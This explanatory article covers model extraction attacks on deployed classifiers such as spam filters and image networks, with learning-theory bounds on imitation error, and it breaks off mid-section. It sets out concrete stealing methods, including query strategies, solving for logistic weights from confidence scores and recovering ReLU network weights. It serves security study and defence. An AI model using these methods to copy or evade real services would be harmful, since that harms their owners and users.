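# Surrogate-model attacks on defended classifiers and the bounds on imitation error

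## What does it mean to imitate a defended classifier, and how is the error measured?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter labels an email "spam" or "legitimate", and a malware detector labels a file "malicious" or "benign". Developers build most classifiers by collecting labelled examples and using a machine learning algorithm to fit a rule to them. They can keep the rule secret but must reveal its outputs for the classifier to be useful. Anyone who observes enough outputs can train a second classifier on them to imitate the first. Researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. The classifier under attack is the target and the copy is the surrogate, though some papers, including *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), call the copy a "substitute".

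An attacker needs little access to a classifier to imitate it. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues describe a spammer who opens a dummy account on a public webmail service, sends messages to the account as queries and observes the spam filter's verdict on each one.

The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker collects the target's answers to queries and trains the surrogate on them. In the second, the attacker uses the surrogate to prepare an attack on the target. This needs no further queries and arouses no suspicion, because the surrogate runs on the attacker's own machine, where the attacker can inspect all its internals. A spammer, for example, would look for a message that the surrogate passes and then send it through the real filter. If the message gets past the real filter too, the attack is said to transfer. Most of the defences discussed here act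 on the first stage. A defender may draw one classifier from a pool at random for each query (random switching), combine several classifiers by a fixed rule (a deterministic ensemble), or distort the answers, in the hope of making the surrogate worse.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts attackers by motive. Some are thieves who want a model that does the same job as the target without paying for the data, design and training. Others are doing reconnaissance and want a copy on which to prepare a later attack, such as evading the target or inferring something about its training data. A thief is happy for the copy to correct the target's mistakes, but a spammer trying to evade a filter most needs the copy to reproduce them, because those mistakes let spam through.

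### What the attacker knows

Five things decide how hard the first stage is.

Features are the measurements that the target computes from an input. Theoretical work usually assumes that the attacker can query any point in feature space. Nelson and colleagues point out that this assumption is generous to the attacker, because several emails may map to the same list of word counts, and some lists correspond to no email that anyone could send.

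Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, assume that the attacker knows which family of models the target belongs to, but not which member it is. In practice, the attacker's knowledge of the family may be partial, as when a company has adapted its image classifier from a public one.

The attacker's knowledge of the distribution of ordinary inputs matters too. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker 1.3 million public images to use against a model trained on a billion private ones. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead consider an attacker who knows nothing about typical inputs and makes up queries from scratch.

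The form of the answer can matter more than any of these. Some services return only a hard label, which names the class. Others add a confidence score for the winning class, scores for several classes, or the raw numbers from which the network computes its scores. If the target is a linear rule over D features and returns its raw score, an attacker can solve for the rule exactly with D + 1 well-chosen queries, whereas an attacker who sees only hard labels has to search for it.

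The last factor is the query budget, the number of queries the attacker can afford or can make unnoticed. Money barely limits attacks on simple targets. Chandrasekaran and colleagues put the cost of copying most undefended linear classifiers at nine cents in Amazon queries. Detection may limit the attacker sooner, because large numbers of probes look suspicious and spreading them over many accounts takes a spammer more effort.

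### Accuracy, imitation error and equivalence

Write t for the target, s for the surrogate and D for a stated distribution of inputs. The imitation error is

Pr[s(x) ≠ t(x)], with x drawn from D.

The surrogate's fidelity is one minus this mismatch rate. Neither measure uses the true labels, unlike accuracy, which compares the surrogate with those labels rather than with the target. *DivQAT* (2025), a paper on defending compressed image networks, calls the mismatch rate "disagreement". In the theory of random switching, "disagreement" means Δ, the disagreement between two classifiers in the defender's own pool.

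Ten emails are enough to pull the two apart. In the table S stands for spam and L for legitimate.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Imitation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | S | S | S | S | S | L | L | L | L | L | | |
| Target | S | S | S | S | L | S | L | L | L | L | 80% | |
| Surrogate A | L | S | S | S | S | L | L | L | L | L | 90% | 30% |
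| Surrogate B | S | L | S | S | L | S | L | L | L | L | 70% | 10% |

Surrogate A filters spam better than the target but imitates it poorly, giving different answers on emails 1, 5 and 6. Surrogate B is the worst filter of the three, yet it reproduces both of the target's mistakes and differs from it only on email 2. Email 5 is spam that the target lets through. A spammer using B will find it because B lets it through too, whereas a spammer using A will discard it because A blocks it, and will waste an attempt on email 1, which A lets through but the target blocks.

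With two classes, the surrogate and target differ exactly when one is right and the other wrong. The imitation error therefore equals the target's error plus the surrogate's error, minus twice the probability that both are wrong. This is 20% + 10% − 0 = 30% for A and 20% + 30% − 40% = 10% for B. Two very accurate classifiers therefore cannot differ much, and experiments on easy tasks support this. The best copy that Jagielski and colleagues made of a digit classifier with 4,000 queries had 97.07% accuracy and 97.61% fidelity. On harder tasks, accuracy and fidelity can differ more. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a 2026 benchmark of attacks on language models, ranked six attacks at 1,000 queries each. One attack produced a copy that came close to the best task accuracy but whose outputs resembled the target's least.

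Functional equivalence is stricter than low imitation error because the surrogate must give the same answer as the defended classifier on every possible input, including inputs that nobody would ever send. (Identical internal weights would be stricter still, but are out of reach because many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function.) Jagielski and colleagues prove that achieving equivalence can take an infeasible number of queries. They construct small two-layer networks that respond only on a p^(−k) fraction of the input space, where p is the number of values a feature can take and k grows with the width of the network. In the worst case, finding that region takes on the order of p^k queries, which is about 10^24 for 256 values and k = 10. Yet a surrogate that missed the region would have an imitation error of practically zero on uniformly random inputs.

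A claim about fidelity therefore has to state the distribution of inputs on which it was measured. The same paper trained copies of a clothing-image classifier repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random elements of training. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on images altered to cause mistakes and 60.2% on random noise. An evader uses altered inputs, so the 93.4% figure does not apply. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, makes a similar point that natural test data may never reach some branches of a decision tree, and a copy can get those branches wrong without lowering its measured fidelity.

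A single average also doesn't show which people get different answers. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied classifiers for US census data, then made 5,000 slight variants of each copy by switching off a small share of its units at random. On an income task, even among the variants closest to the original copy, the most deviant one differed from that copy on 8 to 10% of people. Between 20 and 74% of people received a contrary answer from at least one of the 5,000 variants, but an attacker holds only one copy, so the 8 to 10% figure is more informative about imitation.

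### Three meanings of error for a random target

Under random switching the same email can pass at noon and fail a minute later, so t(x) no longer has a single value to match. What remains fixed is the vote share v(x), the probability that the target answers "positive" on x. From it one can define the weighted majority rule, the fixed classifier that answers "positive" wherever v(x) exceeds one half. The imitation error of a surrogate can then mean any of three things:

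- the probability that its answer differs from a fresh random answer of the target;
- the average distance between the vote share it predicts and the true one;
- the probability that its answer differs from that of the weighted majority rule.

In a simple example, the defender's pool has two classifiers that disagree on 20% of inputs (Δ = 20%), and the defender uses the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. Where the two agree, the defender's output is deterministic. Where they disagree, the majority rule gives the same output as the first classifier. Three surrogates score as follows.

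| Surrogate | Against a fresh answer | Distance from vote share | Against the majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the first classifier | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| Exact copy of the second classifier | 14% | 14% | 20% |
| Exact copy of the whole scheme, with its own 70/30 draws | 8.4% | 0% | 6% |

The surrogate in the last row is a perfect replica of the defended system, yet against fresh answers it does worse than a copy of one component. This is because two independent 70/30 draws differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while a fixed guess at the likelier answer is wrong with probability 0.3. No surrogate, even a randomized one, can have a smaller error than this majority rule, which is known in learning theory as the Bayes optimal predictor for the target's answers. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) sets the proof as an exercise.

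The first two measures agree for a surrogate that gives only hard labels, as the first two rows show, but they differ once the surrogate can report a probability. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) write that an attacker can reverse engineer a randomised scheme only imperfectly. They are measuring the surrogate against the scheme's random answers. The 6% in the first row is an error floor in that sense. It remains however many queries the attacker makes, and even an attacker who knew both classifiers and the 70/30 split exactly would still face it.

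### What it means to learn a rule

Claims about how well an attacker can imitate a target borrow three ideas from learning theory.

A hypothesis class is the set of classifiers from which a learner chooses. For example, suppose a filter gives each message a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags every message at or above some cut-off. The class of threshold rules contains one such rule for each possible cut-off, so learning within this class means choosing a cut-off.

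PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", says what counts as success. Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984. In the general version that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give, an algorithm learns a class H if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a number of examples m(ε, δ) that suffices whatever the distribution. From that many independent examples the algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier h for which

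error(h) ≤ (smallest error of any classifier in H) + ε.

Here ε is the shortfall one tolerates, and δ is the chance of an unlucky sample.

Suppose the target is a threshold rule and the attacker, who sees the scores, uses the lowest score flagged so far as the surrogate's cut-off. The surrogate can then be wrong only on scores between the true cut-off and its own. Its error exceeds ε only if none of the m observed messages scored in a band of probability ε just above the true cut-off. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). So ln(1/δ)/ε messages are enough to keep the error at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, 93 messages are enough. An attacker who chooses the queries can locate the cut-off with far fewer.

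The "smallest error" term was zero there because the target belonged to the class. Now suppose the target flags only scores between 40 and 60, scores are spread evenly, and the attacker still considers only thresholds. The best threshold flags nothing and is wrong 20% of the time. PAC learning then guarantees only an error of at most 20% plus ε, and more queries cannot remove the 20%. Vorobeychik and Li include this error in their definition by calling a target γ-reverse-engineerable if the attacker can get within γ + ε of the target's actual behaviour, rather than of the best rule in the attacker's class.

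The third idea is the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), which measures how rich a class of rules is. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a rule for every possible way of labelling them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single score either label, but can never flag the lower of two scores and pass the higher. Rules that flag an interval have dimension 2 because they can label two scores in any way, but cannot flag the outer two of three scores and pass the middle one. Straight lines in the plane have dimension 3. The number of random examples that suffices for a given ε and δ grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, so a richer class of targets takes more queries to imitate.

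Chandrasekaran and colleagues apply these terms to attacks. Given an error measure, a tolerance ε and a budget of q queries, they count an attack as successful if, for every target in the class, it produces a surrogate whose error is within ε with a stated probability. They leave the choice of error measure open. An attacker who invents queries has no natural distribution over which to measure error, and may have to settle for the error on uniformly random inputs or the distance between the target's weights and the surrogate's.

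### Learning just enough to evade

An evader may not need a low imitation error. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) builds a theory on this observation. The attacker starts with one input that the target flags and one that it passes, may query any input, and has a cost function that measures how much worse each input is than the ideal one. For a spammer, the ideal is the original sales pitch, and the cost might be the number of words changed. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that the target passes. The attacker must find a passing input at this cost, or within a constant factor of it, using a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem.

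Lowd and Meek list three departures from PAC learning. The attacker does not have to learn the whole decision surface, no distribution governs the inputs, and success depends on the attacker's costs. Their result for linear filters with yes-or-no features shows how much the first departure can matter. Even deciding whether a given feature ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But the attacker can always efficiently find an input that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

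The experiments targeted two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated attacker could change only words from a short list. In 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the attacker never found a single word that changed the verdict. In more than half of the remaining runs, the disguised message's cost was within 17% of the optimum, and the highest cost was 50% above it. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. These cost and query figures exclude the failed runs, so they somewhat overstate the attack's performance.

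In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) renamed the task the near-optimal evasion problem. They extended it to every classifier for which either the flagged or the passed inputs form a convex set, one with no dents or holes. An attacker solves the problem by finding a passing input whose distance from the input they want to send is at most (1 + ε) times the minimum. Imitating such a classifier by learning a general convex boundary can take a number of queries exponential in the number of features, while evading it takes only polynomially many when distance is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature.

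After any series of queries, many classifiers remain consistent with the answers. Building a faithful surrogate requires querying until the remaining candidates agree almost everywhere, but an evader can stop once one input is a near-optimal evasion for all of them, however much they differ elsewhere. These proofs assume a fixed, deterministic target, so each answer stays true. *Classifier Evasion*, by the same group, leaves open whether random answers make evasion provably harder, noting that each query then reveals only a little about the underlying probabilities.

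## How is a surrogate trained from a classifier's answers?

Attackers usually train a surrogate in a loop. They choose some inputs, collect the target's answers, fit a model to them, and use that model to choose the next inputs, repeating until the copy seems good enough or the query budget runs out. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that this closely resembles active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Active learning exists because human labellers are slow and expensive. In an attack, the target does the labelling, and each label uses up part of the query budget.

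Choosing queries well can greatly reduce the number needed. For the threshold filter described above, 93 random messages were enough to keep the error at or below 5% with 99% confidence. An attacker who can write a message with any suspicion score would try 50 first, then 25 or 75 depending on the verdict, and keep halving the range. After five queries, the cut-off lies within a range about 3 points wide, so if scores are evenly spread, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 3%. For linear rules with d features, the number of random examples needed grows roughly with d/ε, while the number of well-chosen ones grows roughly with d log(1/ε), at least for well-behaved input distributions.

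### Starting, fitting and stopping

The attacker needs some sample inputs to start. In *'Security Theater'*, a paper on probing attacks against security classifiers, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) begin with at least one legitimate and one malicious input, so that the classifier's boundary lies between them. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) suggest starting with ten images of each digit when the target classifies handwritten digits. The images need not come from the target's training data.

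Next the attacker chooses what kind of model to fit. An attacker who knows the target's model family can use the same one. Otherwise, the attacker can choose based on the task. For example, a convolutional network suits almost any image-classification task. Papernot and colleagues found that the type, number and size of the surrogate's layers had relatively little effect on whether attacks transferred. However, *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, cites later work in which surrogates with exactly the target's architecture produced higher transfer rates.

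Knowing when to stop is harder for a real attacker than for a researcher. Chandrasekaran and colleagues ended most of their runs when the surrogate's weights came within a set distance of the target's, but an attacker cannot measure that distance. They got similar errors and query counts when they instead stopped once the surrogate had changed little over the last several rounds, which an attacker can check. An attacker could also hold back some of the target's answers as a test set, but getting those answers takes queries too.

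### Which inputs to send

Natural inputs are the obvious choice for an attacker who has them, because they resemble what the target normally receives, and the target's answers show how it behaves in the regions that count towards imitation error. Natural inputs that the attacker never sends to the target also help, as unlabelled training data. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, which trains a model on a few labelled images together with many unlabelled ones, for which the model predicts the labels itself. With 250 queries to a classifier of house-number digits, the surrogate agreed with the target on 96.4% of test images, against 79.5% for ordinary training on the same number of answers. For a classifier of small colour photographs, the figures were 88.8% and 53.6%. In both cases, 250 queries with MixMatch gave higher agreement than 4,000 without it. However, the unlabelled images were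 the target's own training images, which an attacker would not usually have.

When a surrogate is trained on natural data, its agreement with the target can also overstate how much the queries contributed, because two good classifiers agree on most photographs anyway. In the same paper's attack on a model trained on a billion private images, the attacker queried the target with all 1.3 million public images, and the larger surrogate reached 96.2% agreement, measured on each model's five most likely classes. A network of the same design, trained on those images with only their public labels and no queries, reached 95.1%.

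Attackers without natural data have to make up inputs. Random noise is the easiest kind to generate, but it often fails. Papernot and colleagues found that surrogates did not learn from random noise labelled by the target, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the target was built for. Oliynyk and colleagues mention another noise-based attack that worked on classifiers of handwritten digits but not of colour photographs. Even when random inputs resemble real ones, many fall deep inside one class, where the attacker could have predicted the answer. Sethi and colleagues therefore generate queries close to the boundary between classes and spread them along it.

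The attacker does not know where the target's boundary is, but can compute the current surrogate's boundary without querying the target. Papernot and colleagues use a related idea. For each image already collected, they calculate how the surrogate's score for the image's label would respond to a small change in each pixel. (The full table of these rates of change is called the Jacobian.) They then move the image a small step in the direction given by the signs of those rates, query the target for the new image's label, and retrain the surrogate. This concentrates queries where the surrogate's output is changing, which is where an error in the boundary is most likely to show.

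Each round doubles the collection, so n starting images become n·2^ρ after ρ rounds. A hundred images would grow to 6,400 in six rounds. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) limits the growth by doubling the collection for the first σ rounds and then adding κ randomly selected new inputs per round, for a total of n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With σ = 3 and κ = 400, the same six rounds would take 2,000 queries.

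Papernot and colleagues used only hard labels and knew neither the target's design nor its training data. One target, which MetaMind had trained automatically and hosted online, misclassified 84.24% of the images the researchers had altered using their surrogate. With simpler surrogates based on logistic regression, the rate was 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google. These transfer rates show that hard labels alone could support an attack in 2016, but they do not measure the surrogates' imitation error on ordinary images. The researchers state that their method is not meant to maximise the surrogate's accuracy.

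Instead of collecting realistic inputs, the attacker can make them with a generator, a second neural network that turns random numbers into images. The attacker trains it to produce useful queries. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, attacks that train the surrogate on artificial images alone usually need millions of queries, typically at least 100 for every image in the target's training set. Many also start from a generator already trained by someone else on real photographs. Papers often call these attacks "data-free", although they rely indirectly on a large collection of natural images.

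### What scores add

Some attackers can skip most of this searching, because the target returns a score along with the label. Suppose the target is a linear model with two features whose raw score is

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂.

If the input (0, 0) scores 2, then a₀ = 2. If (1, 0) scores 5, then a₁ = 3, and if (0, 1) scores 1, then a₂ = −1. These three queries recover the whole model. A model with d features and an intercept has d + 1 unknowns, so the attacker needs the d + 1 queries mentioned earlier. Each query must add an independent equation. Three points on one line would not be enough here, because the third score would follow from the other two. If the classifier had returned a hard label at (0, 0) instead of a score, the attacker would have learned only that a₀ is not negative.

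Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, turned this into an attack on commercial services. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which converts the linear score into a confidence

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + β))).

Here w holds the feature weights and β is the intercept. The attacker can undo the conversion by computing ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals w·x + β, and then solve linear equations as before. At the time, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values. Against models the researchers had trained in their own Amazon accounts, the attack took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a digit classifier, and 1,485 queries and 149 seconds to copy a model of census data. Both copies agreed with their targets on every input tested.

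Equation solving also works on some neural networks. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that it takes one to four queries per parameter. The attacker must know the target's architecture to write down the equations, but the queries can be meaningless inputs. For learned surrogates, by contrast, the architecture matters little and the inputs matter a lot.

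Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of tests until they reach an end point called a leaf, have no such equations. An attacker can still use their confidence values to copy them. Each value depends on the training examples that reached a particular leaf, so it roughly identifies that leaf. The attacker can vary the input and see when the value changes, which indicates a different leaf. Tramèr and colleagues copied two trees hosted by BigML this way, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

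The natural countermeasure is to return only hard labels, without scores. Tramèr and colleagues also tested this, and still produced copies that matched their targets on more than 99% of the input space for several kinds of model. For neural networks and linear models with many classes, copying from labels alone took up to 100 times as many queries as equation solving.

### Linear classifiers from hard labels

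Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured how many queries an attacker needs against linear classifiers that always answer truthfully. The attacker in their main experiment tracks the version space, meaning all the linear rules consistent with the answers so far. Each new query is an input that splits those rules, so either answer eliminates many of them. This is the halving strategy from the threshold example, extended to many dimensions. The algorithm came from earlier work on active learning and needed about 50 lines of code.

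On a digit dataset with 64 features, the attack needed 900 queries to reduce the geometric error to 10^(−4), which cost nine cents at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query. With raw scores, 65 queries would have been enough to recover a rule with 64 features and an intercept, so hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries by about 14 in this case. The computation took under two minutes. Each further step down in error raised the number of queries by a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.5.

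The geometric error is the straight-line distance between the target's weights and the surrogate's after scaling both to length 1. It differs from imitation error but can be converted into it under a strong assumption. If inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and both boundaries pass through the origin, two linear rules disagree with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between their weight vectors. A geometric error of 10^(−4) then corresponds to an imitation error of about 0.003%. Real inputs are less evenly distributed, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that a small geometric error often does not correspond directly to a small error on real data.

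They compared their results with those of Lowd and Meek's method, which locates the boundary by searching along one feature at a time.

| Dataset | Active learner's queries (approx.) | Lowd and Meek's queries | Lowd and Meek's geometric error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 717 | 1,879 | 0.665 |
| Breast cancer | 295 | 940 | 0.162 |
| Wine | 113 | 189 | 0.071 |

The active learner in the table is a second algorithm, which stopped at a geometric error of 0.01. It used fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method and was more precise on all three datasets. On the digits, Lowd and Meek's method produced weights about 39 degrees away from the target's, which would mean an imitation error of about 22% under the even-directions assumption. The version-space attack needed only 400 queries on the breast cancer data to get its error below 10^(−4). Lowd and Meek's method is slow when some features have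 very small weights, because the attacker must move a long way along such a feature before the verdict changes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, though, since they designed the method to find inputs that pass the filter with little change from what the attacker wants to send, not to minimise geometric error.

All these figures assume that the classifier always gives the same, correct answer to the same query. Queries very close to the boundary are also the ones whose answers a randomised defence can disturb most.

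### Curved boundaries and decision trees

A kernel support vector machine classifies an input by its similarity to stored training examples, which allows the boundary to curve. Tramèr and colleagues had attacked such models by searching for the target's boundary with repeated queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues moved the search onto the attacker's computer. Their attack generates many random inputs, scores each with the surrogate, sends the target only the input closest to the surrogate's boundary, and retrains the surrogate. They report using between 5 and 224 times fewer queries. The largest reduction was on census data, from 10,901 queries to 48, and test accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.2%. On the other three datasets, accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points, so part of the reduction in queries there may come from accepting a less accurate copy.

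One algorithm for decision trees queries each candidate input with some probability. The probability is 1 if a tree that disagrees with the current best tree on that input would fit the earlier answers almost as well, and lower otherwise. Hard labels alone were enough for this algorithm, but on census data it took 244,188 queries, about 13 times the 18,323 needed by the method that identifies leaves from the target's extra outputs.

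One of their apparent successes resembles surrogate A in the ten-email example, which was a better filter than its target but a poor copy. For a survey on how people like their steak, the surrogate needed 1,334 queries instead of 5,205 and was 73.1% accurate, while the target was 52.1% accurate. That 21-point gap means the two must disagree on at least 21% of the test inputs.

### Recovering a network's weights exactly

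Surrogates trained to copy neural networks don't imitate them perfectly because training is partly random. In the clothing-image experiment described earlier, giving the surrogate the target's starting weights and order of training data raised agreement on test images only from 93.4% to 93.7%. Jagielski and colleagues therefore developed a second attack that computes the target's weights directly.

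It applies to networks with a single hidden layer of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the attacker moves the input along a straight line, the network's raw score therefore follows a chain of straight segments, with a kink wherever one unit switches on or off. The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker finds a kink for every hidden unit. If an interval contains only one kink, the attacker can extend the straight segments from both ends and compute where they cross, which takes a handful of queries.
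2. At each kink, the attacker measures how the slope changes in different input directions. Only one unit has switched, so the ratios between these changes give the ratios between that unit's incoming weights.
3. Further queries determine which side of the kink is the unit's active side.
4. With the hidden layer known, the final layer is a linear function of the hidden units' outputs, and the attacker can solve for it as before.

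The scale of each unit's weights remains unknown, but this does not matter, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

For a digit classifier with 12,500 parameters, the attack took about 150,000 queries and produced a copy that agreed with the target on all 10,000 test images. For one with 100,000 parameters, it took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy differed from the target on two images. Both attacks used roughly 12 queries per parameter. In larger networks, occasional errors in measuring slopes made some of the recovered values wrong. Jagielski and colleagues corrected for this by keeping the recovered first-layer weights and learning the remaining values from data, which gave 99.3% agreement for a network with 400,000 parameters.

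This 2019 attack needs raw scores with 64-bit precision, and its inventors acknowledge that perturbing the scores or returning only labels defeats it. Deeper networks were also harder to attack because the kinks of different layers are mixed together, the attacker controls the inputs of later layers only indirectly, and small numerical errors in one layer grow in the next.

### How good is the evidence on learned copies?

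Most attacks on neural networks still train a surrogate, and they now commonly use hard labels. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers in their review by what the attacker knows. In the largest group, with at most 11 papers, the attacker sees only hard labels, uses a different architecture from the target's and has only images unrelated to the target's task. Most experiments in the review used fewer than 50,000 queries. Some studies compared scores with labels directly and found that scores still produce better copies.

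Few of the results are comparable, so it is difficult to say how much the attacks have improved. The review distinguishes four kinds of data that an attacker may have, three kinds of answer, and whether or not the surrogate shares the target's architecture. Results can be compared fairly only within one of the 24 resulting combinations. A quarter of the combinations had no papers, and more than half had three or fewer. Only a small fraction of the papers stated what their attacker was assumed to know, and some of those ran experiments that did not match their stated assumptions.

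The papers also had no measure of success in common. Accuracy was the most common, and fidelity, the measure that bears on imitation error, was often missing. Transfer rates are even harder to compare because the maximum alteration to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 in the 12 papers whose settings Oliynyk and colleagues list. Larger alterations generally transfer more easily, so a high rate may reflect the size of the alteration more than the quality of the surrogate.

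The choice of targets probably makes the attacks look more effective than they are. Of the 47 papers, 45 used small, standard image collections of digits, clothing or ten kinds of object, and attacks on digit classifiers generally do better than attacks on harder tasks. None of the papers tested vision transformers or the other advanced architectures listed in the review. Only 7 stated whether the target had started from pre-trained weights, and only 18 did so for the surrogate. A surrogate that shares its pre-training with the target already resembles it before the attack, and a reader could mistake that resemblance for a result of the attack.

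Query counts need similar care. Many papers report the maximum number of queries allowed, although the surrogate may have stopped improving long before reaching it. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting both the maximum and the number at which improvement stopped, and relating them to the size of the target or its training set, since 50,000 queries mean something different for a small digit classifier than for a large photo classifier. They also compare the counts with a survey of models in use. Outsiders could not query most of these models at all, and some of the others allowed fewer than 1,000 queries or even fewer than 100. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, but a monitoring system can sometimes cut off a suspicious client after about 100 queries. Only a small fraction of the published attacks were tested with fewer than 1,000 queries.

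## Why can an attacker learn a fixed rule that the defender could learn?

A target that always answers the same input in the same way gives error-free training data to anyone who wants to copy it. Vorobeychik and Li proved in 2014 that an attacker can exploit this if the defender picked the target from a class of rules that some algorithm can learn efficiently. The attacker runs the same algorithm on the target's answers and can make the imitation error as small as they like by collecting more answers.

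### The theorem and its proof

Let H be the defender's hypothesis class and P the distribution of inputs. H is efficiently learnable if a single algorithm PAC-learns it for every distribution of labelled inputs, with both the number of examples and the running time polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

Write ĥ for the rule in H with the smallest error on the defender's own task, and suppose the defender uses it as the target. Under Theorem 2.1, an attacker who sees ĥ(x) for enough inputs x drawn from P can efficiently find a surrogate s that satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

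Pr[s(x) ≠ ĥ(x)] ≤ ε.

The proof takes four steps:

1. The attacker draws inputs from P and labels each one with the target's answer ĥ(x), ignoring the true labels.
2. The target itself belongs to H and makes no errors on these new labels, so the smallest error in H is now zero.
3. H is learnable for every distribution of labelled inputs, including this one. The defender's algorithm therefore returns a rule s with an error of at most 0 + ε.
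4. An error on the new labels is a disagreement with the target, so this error is the imitation error.

The argument doesn't require ĥ to be the best rule in H, so an attacker can copy a badly chosen rule from H just as easily.

The attacker's problem is also easier than the defender's. Often no rule in the defender's class fits the true labels perfectly, and learning then takes more data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, for every VC dimension d, some classes require a number of examples that grows like d/ε². The attacker's labels come from a rule inside the class, so about d/ε examples are enough. At ε = 1%, that is a hundred times fewer, ignoring constants.

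Vorobeychik and Li tested the theorem on emails from the Enron collection. They trained two common spam classifiers, naive Bayes and a support vector machine, and had a simulated attacker run the same algorithm on each classifier's answers. The results broadly matched the theorem, more closely for the support vector machine, which was the better learner. But the attacker had the right algorithm, the right features and emails from the same collection, so the experiment did not test the theorem's main premises.

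### How many answers the attacker needs

For a finite class, the attacker can return any rule that agrees with all the answers so far. Call a rule bad if its imitation error exceeds ε. A bad rule matches the target on m random inputs with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). This falls to δ or below once

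m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Suppose a filter blocks every message that contains a word from a secret blocklist, and the attacker knows that the list has exactly ten words from a public vocabulary of 1,000. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 such lists, a number whose natural logarithm is 53.9. The attacker needs (53.9 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 5,850, messages to get an imitation error of at most 1% with 99% confidence. If the attacker doesn't know the length of the list, there are 2^1000 possible lists, and the attacker needs about 69,800 messages. The number of possible lists grows by a factor of about 10^277, but the number of messages needed grows only by a factor of 12.

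But learning from fewer messages can require more computation. An attacker who allows lists of any length can start with the whole vocabulary and cross out every word that appears in a passed message. The remaining list agrees with every answer. An attacker who wants a short list must find a few words that account for all the blocked messages, and finding the shortest such list is NP-hard in general.

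Infinite classes need the VC dimension d in place of ln|H|. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the classic bound for any algorithm that returns a rule in agreement with all the answers:

m ≥ κ(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε,

where κ is a constant that does not depend on the class. No algorithm can manage with fewer than the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε random examples in the worst case. Steve Hanneke closed the gap between the two bounds with the algorithm in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015).

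A construction in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) shows why an attacker needs so many random examples, and it applies to the blocklist. Blocklists of any length have VC dimension 1,000 because they can label the 1,000 one-word messages in every possible way. Suppose 96% of messages are empty and the other 4% contain one word each, with all words equally common. The attacker can only guess about words that haven't come up, and will get about half of them wrong. To reduce the error to 1%, the attacker must see about 500 different words. Only one message in 25 contains a word, so this takes at least about 12,500 messages. An attacker who could write the messages would need 1,000 queries, one per word, to learn the exact list.

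A more complex target requires more queries from the attacker but sets no lower limit on its imitation error, as long as the attacker's class contains the target. Suppose the defender deploys a majority vote of k rules from H. The vote may lie outside H, in which case the theorem for H no longer covers it, but the attacker can switch to the class of all such votes, whose VC dimension is at most O(k log k) times that of H. The defender also needs more training data to learn a rule from a richer class.

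### Random examples and chosen queries

The difference between waiting for messages and writing them grows as the attacker demands more precision. For a linear classifier with d = 64 features, the growth rates given earlier work out as follows, using natural logarithms:

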